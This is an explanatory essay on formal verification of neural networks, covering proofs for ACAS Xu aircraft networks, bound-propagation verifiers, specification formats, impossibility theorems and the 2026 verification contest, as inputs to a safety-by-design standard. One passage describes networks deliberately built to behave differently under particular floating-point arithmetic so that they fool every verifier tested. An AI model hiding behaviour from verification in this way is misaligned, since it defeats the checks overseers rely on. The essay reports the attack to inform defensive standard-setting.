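# Formal guarantees on neural network behaviour, and how a safety-by-design standard could be divided

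## What a formal guarantee is and what a safety standard needs from it

A formal guarantee is a statement about a system's behaviour that follows by mathematical proof from stated assumptions. Engineers have long used such proofs for computer chips and some safety-critical software, but most neural networks, which underlie nearly all of today's AI, lack them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between programs that attempt such proofs, and describes proving how neural networks behave as an open problem despite years of effort. Policymakers have begun to ask for AI that is safe by design. A standard with that aim would require developers to show from a system's construction, as well as from tests, that it stays within stated limits. How much formal guarantees could contribute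 to such a standard depends on what they cover, which is easiest to see in a very small network.

### A function with learned weights

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple units, called nodes or neurons. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed numbers, called weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear rule to the sum. One very common rule, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. A training program adjusts the weights over many rounds until the outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody chooses them individually.

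Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, work through a case that fits on a page. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and picks class 1 or class 2 according to which of two output scores is higher. Its steps are:

- first layer: a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- second layer: c = max(0, 0.5a − 0.2b) and d = max(0, −0.5a + 0.1b)
- outputs: y₁ = c − d and y₂ = d − c

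For the input (1, −1) this gives a = 2, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 0, so the scores are 1 and −1 and the answer is class 1. The same arithmetic can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Whenever x₁ is greater than x₂ and x₁ + x₂ is zero or less, b is zero and a is positive. That makes c positive and d zero, so y₁ exceeds y₂. This argument is a formal guarantee that every input in that wedge of the plane gets class 1.

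The argument was easy because the conditions on the input determined which nodes were on (positive) and which were off (zero). Each combination of on and off nodes gives the network a different linear formula, and a network with n such nodes can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. A network of 300 nodes, tiny by present standards, can have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The weights completely determine the network's behaviour, but a person cannot work out that behaviour by reading them, because a single weight affects a vast number of formulas. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Reluplex* that manual reasoning about large networks is impossible and that only automatic methods could work.

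### Four kinds of evidence about one network

Katz and colleagues tried their own method on 45 networks of about that size from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes in five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. It returns five scores, one for each possible advisory: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. Suppose a safety engineer wants to know whether such a network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft closes in from the left.

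Testing is the obvious first step, and earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues consider too few for the networks. The inputs vary continuously, so a network can give a wrong advisory somewhere between two encounters that it handled correctly. Testing can still prove that a fault exists, because one failure is enough. Simulations had shown that one of the networks disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace, and a later attempt at a proof ran into the same fault.

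A statistical bound uses test results to put an upper limit on how often the network fails. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, start from the operational profile, which is the probability of meeting each possible input in service. The network's generalisation error is the sum of those probabilities over all the inputs it gets wrong. They point out that, for a given profile, this equals the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, a long-established safety standard for electronic systems. If the 1.5 million encounters were independent draws from real traffic, and the network failed in none, its failure rate would be below about two in a million with 95 per cent confidence. A limit proved from the sampling assumptions is also a formal guarantee, called a probabilistic guarantee.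 But the network could still get one rare type of encounter wrong every time, and the guarantee no longer holds if the traffic changes.

Answering the engineer's actual question requires a proof over a set of inputs. Katz and colleagues proved that one network always outputs "strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left, with both conditions defined by exact numerical ranges. The computation took a little over five hours. The proof covers every combination of real numbers in those ranges, including those no simulation would test, but it doesn't cover inputs outside the ranges or the other 44 networks.

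An explanation of the mechanism instead shows an engineer what the network's answer depends on, so that the engineer can judge whether this makes sense in the air. Gopinath and colleagues took one network from the same family and recorded which of its nodes were on and off for some 384,000 inputs with known answers. They found a pattern in the fifth hidden layer that accompanied "clear of conflict" on more than 109,000 of those inputs. They also worked out from a pattern in an earlier layer that, for one position and heading of a distant intruder, the speeds of the two aircraft made no difference to the advisory. Experts on the system confirmed this as a valid and previously unknown property. However, a pattern that accompanies an advisory in the data need not always produce it. Gopinath and colleagues could prove a property based on the fifth-layer pattern within five minutes, after tightening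 the pattern twice, but 12 hours was not enough to prove some other patterns that covered many inputs.

### Specifications and verifiers

A specification is the precise property to be proved, which is that for every input x in a set D, the network's output f(x) lies in a set P. Both sets are fairly easy to write down when the input is five sensor readings, but much harder when it is a camera image or text. Bensalem and colleagues observe that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot program the function themselves.

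A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a given network meets a specification or to find an input for which it doesn't. It can return "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never returns "true" when the network violates the specification. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "true" or "false".

Soundness and completeness are not very useful alone. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, describe a program that searches for a bad input and reports "true" whenever it finds none. This program is complete by their definition because it never misses a true property, but it will also report some false properties as true.

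Soundness matters more than completeness for safety, and many practical verifiers give up completeness to gain speed. They compute bounds that enclose everything the network could output, but these bounds can be too loose to prove a property that is true. *FAME* (2026), a paper on provably sufficient explanations, calls this result a "don't know". Even a complete verifier can run out of time, as Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, did on one property of a 300-node network. Standard writers therefore have to decide whether a product passes when the result is "unknown". Failing it would reject some safe systems, but passing it would defeat the purpose of requiring a proof.

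### What a proof assumes

Every proof holds only under its assumptions, and some of these are easy to overlook. For example, verifiers generally assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network runs on hardware that rounds, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 64-bit floating-point format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1.

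Szász and colleagues turned this into an attack. They built networks that behave well in theory but switch to other behaviour when the machine adds numbers in a particular order or at a particular precision, and the attack misled every verifier they tested. It requires a malicious designer who knows the deployment environment, so it is not evidence that an honestly built network will misbehave. But it shows that a proof about the ideal network may not hold for the deployed one. Katz and colleagues concede a related gap in their own tool, which does not strictly guarantee soundness because it computes with rounded numbers for speed. The organisers of the 2026 verification contest reduced the problem by rerunning every claimed violation in one fixed software environment, but they acknowledge that borderline cases can still change with the numerical details.

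Other assumptions concern things outside the computer. The proof about "strong right" starts from the numbers that enter the network. If a sensor measures the intruder's bearing wrongly, those numbers may fall outside the proved range even though the real aircraft is inside it. The proof also doesn't show that a hard right turn would avoid the collision, which depends on flight dynamics. Finally, someone had to decide that this property was the one worth proving.

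### What a standard is

The International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, Electropedia, defines a standard as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use (entry *standard*, 2013). A technical safety standard typically contains requirements (what must hold), test methods (how to check it) and acceptance criteria (which results count as a pass). For the aircraft network, a requirement might be that the advisory is "strong right" for every input in a listed range. The test method might be to use a sound verifier and the arithmetic of the actual flight computer. The acceptance criterion might be a proof for every listed range, or a failure probability below a set limit where no proof is available.

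In a conformity assessment, the developer or an outside body checks that a product meets a standard. An assessor who did not build the system needs more than a claim that a property was proved, so the documentation should identify the exact network, the specification, the verifier and its version, and the assumptions, including those about hardware.

Ladner and colleagues report that the right answers in the verification contest are usually unknown in advance, and that when two verifiers disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if it comes with an input they can run themselves. They can check such an input by running the network once. There is no equally quick way to check a claimed proof, so the assessor must either trust the verifier or ask for a record of the proof that a simpler program can check line by line.

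Standards are usually voluntary, but a law can give them legal effect. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, AI systems that follow a harmonised standard will have a legal presumption of conformity with the AI Act once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard. Authorities will then start by assuming that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lists delays in preparing these standards among the reasons compliance has been a heavier burden than expected.

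According to the Electropedia entry, standards should be based on the "consolidated results of science, technology and experience". Researchers have published results on proofs about small networks for nearly a decade and hold a yearly contest, but a standard would have far less work to draw on for the networks in today's most capable AI systems.

### "Safety by design"

In AI policy, "safety by design" has at least two largely unrelated meanings. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, uses it for a way of running a company, which doesn't require any mathematical proof. Its *Safety by Design foundations* guide firms in building user safety into their culture, policies and product features, and its position statement *Generative AI* extends this to safety measures at every stage of an AI product's life. In *Is Safety by Design Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World*, Howell (2026) describes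 the regulator as asking platforms to prevent harms through advance design and governance instead of repairing the product afterwards.

Researchers tend to use "safe by design" in a more mathematical sense. LawZero is a Canadian nonprofit that computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 to work on "safe-by-design" AI. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), it announced a mathematical framework for systems that make honest predictions and pursue no goals of their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) places "safe by design" under quantitative verification, alongside bounds on the likelihood of certain behaviours, and compares the hoped-for assurances to those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. According to the paper, current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour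 of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models.

A standard needs a definition of "safety by design" that is narrower than the policy phrase but less demanding than full proof. Here, a safety-by-design standard is one that requires developers to show that a system is safe through how they build it, as well as by testing the finished product. A broad standard would draw on three kinds of evidence. Proved bounds limit what a network can output or how often it can fail. Evidence of safe generalisation gives reason to expect the system to stay within its safety limits on inputs that differ from its training data. Interpretability explains the network's behaviour through its internal computation, as the patterns of on and off nodes did for the aircraft network.

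Anyone drafting such a standard needs to know whether these kinds of evidence can yield formal guarantees for deployed systems. They also need to decide whether one standard should cover every kind of evidence or whether each kind should have a sub-standard with its own requirements and assessment.

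## Stating the property to be proved

The value of a proof depends on the property it establishes. A specification has to state the input set D, the set P of acceptable outputs, and how reliably inputs in D must lead to outputs in P. The strictest requirement is that they always do. A weaker one limits the average failure rate by requiring that f(x) fall outside P with probability at most p when x is drawn from a given distribution, which the specification must also state.

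Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the property can require that, for every prompt in D, the chance of an unacceptable answer is at most p. This can be much stricter than a limit on the average chance across prompts, which a chatbot could meet while always giving a dangerous answer to one rare prompt.

### An image classifier

A common specification for image classifiers is local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for every input within a small, fixed distance of a given input. Katz and colleagues measure that distance by the largest change to any single input value.

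One set of problems in the 2026 verification contest uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose that photograph a shows a ship and that the network labels it correctly. The specification is:

- inputs (D): |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ 1/255 for every i from 1 to 3,072
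- outputs (P): the score for "ship" is higher than each of the other nine scores

Image files normally store 256 levels of brightness, so 1/255 is a change of one level. Even this tiny box can contain more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ different image files, and a proof covers all of them.

The specification is exact, but a network can meet it and still be a poor classifier. A network can be robust around a photograph that it misclassifies, and according to Ladner and colleagues the two networks in this part of the contest label only about 60 and 62 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly. Small changes in brightness may also be the wrong changes to guard against. Another contest problem defines the input set by the movement of a robot's camera, which is closer to what happens in use, but the movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre.

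Someone also has to choose the distance. Katz and colleagues tested five inputs to one aircraft network. At three, the advisory held for every change up to 0.1, but at the other two, a change of 0.05 or less could alter it. They expect engineers will have to set acceptable thresholds individually. Nobody can require the answer to stay fixed around every possible input, because a classifier that gives two different answers must switch between them somewhere. Katz and colleagues therefore define a global version that limits how far the scores can move, but they could prove it only for small networks.

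### An aircraft network

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each of which has 300 nodes. The contest now checks four of them on every network and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Property 3 requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" (COC) when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. These networks advise the action with the lowest score, so the score for COC must not be the lowest.

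The manual for CAISAR, a platform for running verifiers, gives the input ranges. Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

- distance to the intruder: 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
- direction to the intruder: −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead
- intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own: ψ ≥ 3.10, almost exactly opposite
- speeds: v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960
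- required output: COC > min(weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right)

Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they applied it to. However, aircraft at these speeds approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so if they are at the same height they will meet in less than a second. The proof shows that the network raises an alert in this region, but not that the alert comes in time. Specifying "never collide" would not help, because two aircraft can already be too close for any manoeuvre to separate them.

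A specification can also require the wrong thing. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. An assessor therefore needs to review the properties as well as the proofs.

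### A common format for specifications

Different verifiers can work on the same problem only if they read the specification in the same way. Most use VNN-LIB, a text format for properties of networks, together with ONNX, a widely used file format for the networks themselves. A VNN-LIB file describes a violation of the property. For property 3, leaving aside the rescaling that the networks apply to their inputs, it would include lines like these:

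```
(assert (>= X_0 1500.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1800.0))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
```

X_0 is the distance, Y_0 is the score for "clear of conflict" and Y_1 is one of the other scores. The verifier searches for an input that satisfies every line at once. Any such input is a counterexample to the property, and the property holds if the verifier proves that none exists.

The original version had no precise grammar, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools ended up with incompatible variants. The format also assumed one network with one input and one output. Engineers worked around such limits by changing the network. In one contest problem about electrical power grids, the format could not express the trigonometric functions in the physical constraints, so the proposers built those calculations into the network. In such cases, the verifier checks a different network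 from the one anybody would deploy.

Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and can express several kinds of property that 1.0 could not:

- Properties of several networks, or of several copies of one network. Monotonicity, for example, means that raising an input never lowers the output, and stating it requires two copies to compare. An engineer can also state that a network still behaves the same after retraining or compression.
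- Properties of networks with several inputs or outputs, such as one that takes an image together with data about it.
- Conditions on values inside the network, at the output of a hidden layer.
- The type of number in use, such as 32-bit floating point.

The last of these addresses the rounding problem. If the specification writer declares the numbers as "real", the verifier may treat the network's arithmetic as exact, and the writer accepts that the result may be unsound on actual hardware. A standard could disallow proofs with that declaration unless the developer deals with rounding separately.

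Every benchmark in the main part of the 2026 contest came with a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, and four in the extended part existed only in 2.0. The format supports addition, subtraction and multiplication, but it still cannot express trigonometric functions or probabilities. ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute, so Roy and colleagues define VNN-LIB relative to the meaning those operations have in a given ONNX version. They stress that a verification record should include the version numbers of both VNN-LIB and ONNX.

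### Sentences in boxes

All these examples rely on inputs that can change by a small amount. This doesn't work for text, because adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning and a completely different wording can preserve it. *NLP Verification* (2024), by Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, describes the method behind a contest benchmark called safeNLP. It starts from the practical case of laws that require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user asks. To comply, the chatbot has to recognise the question however the user words it.

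The workaround is to convert sentences into numbers. In safeNLP, a language model called Sentence-BERT maps each sentence to a point, called an embedding, in a 30-dimensional space. The researchers take a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" and generate variants with the same meaning by changing characters, replacing words or asking a larger model to rephrase it. They then draw the smallest box that contains the points for all the variants. A small network with 128 hidden nodes classifies the points, and the specification requires it to give every point in the box the correct class. The contest uses 1,080 of these specifications, drawn from one dataset about chatbot disclosure and another about medical questions.

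Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but Casadio and colleagues note that usually only a tiny fraction of them correspond to real sentences. They call the mismatch between points and sentences the embedding gap. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. A larger box would contain more paraphrases, but the property would be harder to prove. Boxes based on variants of a sentence contained more paraphrases than boxes of a fixed size around a point, and the property was easier to prove for them.

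Sentences with a different meaning can also fall inside the box. When the researchers asked a model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which does not ask whether the chatbot is human. If the point representing this new sentence lies in the box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

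An engineer can run the classifier on any sentence that someone has already typed, so the proof is useful only for sentences that nobody has tried. But nobody can list those sentences, because the mapping from text to points cannot be reversed. The proof also takes Sentence-BERT's output as given, although that model is far larger than the classifier. A standard that accepted such proofs would need to require more than the share of boxes proved. Casadio and colleagues propose two measures that would help: how many new paraphrases land in the proved boxes, and how often sentences with the wrong meaning do.

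### Harm has no agreed formula

For a general-purpose chatbot, the output condition is missing as well. "Causes no harm" would require a set P of harmless answers, and nobody has an agreed formula for one. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks". The request could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and an answer that suits the historian might also help the thief. Whether it does harm depends on events after the text leaves the model, which are not part of f(x). Vassilev avoids the difficulty by defining unacceptable prompts as those that the operator's policy prohibits. This makes the problem easier to state, but a proof would then cover compliance with the policy and not the harm the policy is meant to prevent.

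Some AI safety researchers conclude that talk of verifying such a model is meaningless. Verification checks a product against requirements it could fail. A ladder maker, for example, can state a maximum load, test to that load and reject any ladder that bends. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour from a model, covers many known types of failure, but it often has no agreed criterion for failure and no statement of which uses the tests cover. These researchers consider a model released without such a statement unsafe, whatever the testers found.

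One reply is that the lack of a standard leaves buyers knowing less about the risk but doesn't change the risk itself, just as a ladder is equally strong whether or not anyone has written a standard for it. Testers who try hard but fail to make a model do something dangerous also learn something, even without a pass mark. Others object that safety is a property of an application rather than a model, since the same model may be fine for drafting letters but unfit for prescribing drugs.

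These replies weaken the claim that a model without a standard is unsafe, but the argument's main point still holds for anyone writing a standard. An assessor cannot decide whether a product passes without knowing what would make it fail. The point about applications suggests where to look for criteria. A specification cannot include "causes no harm", but it can include "no dose exceeds the licensed maximum" for a medical system that outputs its doses as numbers.

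### Limits on proving everything

Some researchers argue that formal guarantees for AI are limited because complete verification is mathematically impossible. But Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed theorems of this type in *Impossibility Results in AI* and found that some are too specific, or rest on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply.

The clearest recent example concerns an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that no rulebook can cover exactly the programs that never perform a forbidden action, if every entry must come with evidence that a machine can check. Running a program will eventually reveal any violation, but no method can confirm safety in every case. The proof uses programs of the form "finish this calculation, then perform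 the forbidden action". Such a program is safe exactly when the calculation never ends, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every calculation.

The theorem assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory. With a time limit, a gatekeeper can always find the answer by running the program for that long in isolation. A faster checker must sometimes abstain or make mistakes. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty is not typical and comes from programs designed to defeat the checker. The theorem also allows proofs about individual programs. An operator who needs only certain programs may be able to use a checkable list that includes all of them and no forbidden ones.

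In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a more widely publicised result, Vassilev's proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof adapts an argument related to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev assumes a system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power, and a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and has a proof the checker can verify. For any such checker, some true statement about which prompts a policy blocks has no proof that the checker will ever accept.

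The proof uses the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n". There are only finitely many programs of length n or less but infinitely many blocked prompts, so the statement is true for most of them. A program can search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, and then output x. This program has to contain n, but writing n takes only about log₂ n binary digits, so for large n the program is shorter than n. If it finished, a program shorter than n would have output x, which contradicts the statement just proved. The checker can therefore never accept such a proof when n is large.

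The true statement that the checker fails to prove is about the length of computer programs, and a guardrail never needs to prove anything of that kind. For example, a simple filter can perfectly enforce a policy that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb", even though the theorem still applies. The theorem therefore does not support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A second version, for prompts of limited length, has an additional problem. In one of its two cases, the statement that the checker fails to prove is false, so the checker has not missed a truth.

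NIST advises continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to recover when an attack succeeds. This is sensible, but the evidence for it is empirical. Vassilev cites tests in which prompt attacks against AI agents succeeded almost every time. The filter for "bomb" would fail in practice because attackers can ask for the same thing in other words. This is a problem of specification, because the written policy does not fully cover the harm it was meant to prevent.

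A related result from April 2026 uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) encodes an input, the AI system's output and the policy as one string x. The theorem covers any sound proof system that can express the relevant statements and whose proofs a computer can list. Once n is large enough, such a proof system cannot prove the combined statement "x complies with the policy and has complexity above n". Hasan also assumes that, at infinitely many lengths, compliant strings make up at least a fixed share of all strings, which ensures that some compliant strings are very complex.

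Hasan's argument is nearly the same as Vassilev's, and again the part about complexity cannot be proved. Hasan claims that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity. But if the policy is that a vehicle's commanded speed stays below 30 km/h, a program can check the number in the output, however complicated the camera image in the input. Hasan's recommendation to attach a proof of compliance to each output is reasonable, and it depends on the theorem not ruling out such proofs.

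None of these results prevents proofs like those about the ACAS Xu networks. One pass through such a network always takes the same number of steps, so the calculation always ends. A complete verifier can in principle settle any of the ten properties for the idealised network, although the time can grow exponentially with the network's size. An agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to Pérez-Acle's case. A standard for such agents could require developers to restrict them to programs that a checker can prove safe, and fail any program for which the result is "unknown". Some safe programs would then fail too. If the programs have no time limit, Pérez-Acle's theorem shows that a better checker could reduce the number of these failures but never eliminate them.

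## Proving bounds for every input in a set

The leading verifiers use bound propagation: they compute, layer by layer, limits that the network's outputs cannot exceed for any input in the set. If the limits satisfy the specification, the verifier has proved it. If they are too loose, the verifier can tighten them or split the problem into cases. A network with only two nodes, g and h, is enough to show each step:

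- nodes: g = ReLU(x) and h = ReLU(−x)
- output: f(x) = g + h, for x between −1 and 1

Node g is on when x is positive and h is on when x is negative, so f(x) is the distance of x from zero and always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the specification requires f(x) ≤ 1.5. The network clearly meets this requirement, but a verifier has to prove it by a method that also works on networks too large to picture.

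### Interval bounds

The simplest method computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of each node. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so g and h each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are sound, but they do not rule out a value above 1.5, so the verifier returns "unknown".

The same arithmetic works for a layer of any size. If the inputs to a layer lie between l and u, and W⁺ and W⁻ hold its positive and negative weights, the sums that the layer computes lie between:

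- lower limit: W⁺l + W⁻u + b
- upper limit: W⁺u + W⁻l + b

Here b is the constant that each node adds. The calculation takes little compute, but it ignores how the nodes depend on each other. In the example, f(x) could reach 2 only if g and h were both 1, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

The error grows with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the example of two inputs between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next adds those two results. The answer is twice one of the inputs, so it lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4.

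### Linear bounds

A method known as CROWN, first described in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), keeps track of these dependencies. It bounds each node by straight lines instead of constants. Suppose that the input z to a node lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the node always outputs z, and if u is at most zero, it always outputs 0. Such a node is stable and needs no approximation. If z can be either positive or negative, the node is unstable, and the verifier uses two lines:

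αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α is any number from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph over this range. In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so g ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels out, leaving f(x) ≤ 1, which proves the property.

In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each unstable node with one of its lines until only a linear function of the original inputs remains. The sign of the weight determines which line it uses. The verifier can then easily find the linear function's maximum over a box by setting each input to one end of its range. It also needs l and u for every unstable node, which it can get by treating that node as the output.

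### Better slopes

The ends of the range determine the upper line, but the slope α of the lower line can be chosen. The choice matters if the specification also requires f(x) ≥ −0.5. The lower lines are αx for g and −α′x for h, so f(x) ≥ (α − α′)x. With α = 1 and α′ = 0, the bound is x, which can be as low as −1, so the proof fails. With equal slopes, the bound is 0, which is the minimum of f.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a method, known as α-CROWN, that searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that improves the bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, so stopping the search early can leave the bound loose but never false.

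Earlier verifiers got their tightest bounds from linear programming, a general method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. It is slow on large networks and hard to run in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs). With the same limits on the internal nodes, α-CROWN's best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. α-CROWN can get a tighter bound by also adjusting the slopes to tighten those limits.

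### Splitting into cases

Some true properties can't be proved with any choice of slopes. The verifier then uses branch-and-bound. It picks an unstable node and splits the problem into two cases, one where the node's input is at least zero and one where it is negative. The node is linear in each case, so the verifier no longer has to approximate it.

Splitting the example at x = 0 makes even interval bounds exact. For x from 0 to 1, g lies between 0 and 1 and h is 0, so f(x) is at most 1. For x from −1 to 0, h lies between 0 and 1 and g is 0, so the limit is the same. If the bounds fail to prove the property in some case, the verifier splits that case at another node. It stops when it has proved every case or found an input that violates the property. Once a case has no unstable nodes left, it is a linear problem that the verifier can solve exactly.

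Splitting g also halved the range of x, which made the new bounds easy to compute. Deeper in a network, the condition that a node is on may cut the input set along a complicated boundary, and ordinary bound propagation cannot take this into account. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds the condition to the bound with an adjustable multiplier, β.

For example, in the case x ≥ 0, a slope of 0 for h gives the lower bound f(x) ≥ x. A verifier that still searches the full range from −1 to 1 gets a minimum of −1. But since x cannot be negative in this case, x − βx is never greater than x for any β ≥ 0, so f(x) ≥ x − βx also holds. With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0 for every x, which raises the bound from −1 to 0 without changing the range searched. The verifier can search for good values of β and α together, and a GPU can process thousands of cases at once. Wang and colleagues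 report speeds up to a thousand times those of branch-and-bound with linear programming.

A complete verifier must also detect cases that cannot occur. In the example, g and h can't both have negative inputs. Xu and colleagues showed that if the bounding method misses such conflicts, branch-and-bound can fail to settle a property even after it has checked every case. Their verifier runs a linear program to check for conflicts when necessary.

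### Why the worst case is hard

With n unstable nodes, a verifier may have to consider 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates even a simple property is NP-complete. Such an input is quick to check, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide whether one exists for every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

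The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause might be "p or not q or r". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a node that computes ReLU(q − p − r) outputs zero exactly when this clause holds. Other nodes can detect values between 0 and 1. One can then write a specification that an input violates only if it solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and many other hard problems can be translated into 3-SAT.

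This is a statement about the worst case. The 2026 verification contest included 100 networks made from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all. In most networks, many nodes are stable and never need splitting. Reluplex also delayed splitting by letting a node's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, trying to fix the inconsistency, and splitting the node only if necessary. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), this approach can still take exponential time in the worst case but has been promising in practice.

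Nobody can reliably predict from a network's size how long a proof will take. The contest includes a benchmark from a program called ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable nodes. A property that holds for the original also holds for the rewritten network, but is harder to prove. If a standard fails products when the verifier runs out of time, the result can therefore depend on how the developer wrote the network as well as on what it does.

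### What verifiers solved in 2026

The main part of the 2026 contest had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. Each problem consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit. As Ladner and colleagues describe, the organisers ran 13 tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost, using settings supplied by the teams. A correct answer earned 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 points. The organisers then gave the best tool on each benchmark 100 points and scaled the other tools' scores in proportion.

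α,β-CROWN, which combines all the methods above, won with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400. Vibecheck, a new verifier from Stony Brook University, came second with 2,279. Its developers made it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 1,814. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven ranked tools and 16 main benchmarks for that year's contest.

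α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 problems, or 94 per cent. It solved every problem in 13 benchmarks, including all 186 about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks within a limit of 116 seconds each. Some of these had originally taken days, and others had never finished. The table gives the share that each of the top three tools solved in the other 11 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
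|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 35.0% |
| Networks trained for verification | 60 | 63.3% | 55.0% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 59.5% |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 80.0% | 48.9% | 2.2% |
| CORA image classifiers | 180 | 84.4% | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 200 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 55.0% |
| YOLO object detection | 72 | 91.7% | 88.9% | 69.4% |
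| Image generators (cGAN) | 21 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 98.3% | 88.3% | 35.0% |
| Electrical power grids | 69 | 98.6% | 95.7% | 58.0% |
| Robot camera movement | 100 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

A problem counts as solved when a tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Of the 3,164 problems that α,β-CROWN solved, 1,182 had a counterexample. These included 662 of the 1,080 sentence boxes in safeNLP and all 36 of the traffic-sign problems it solved. No tool proved any traffic-sign property.

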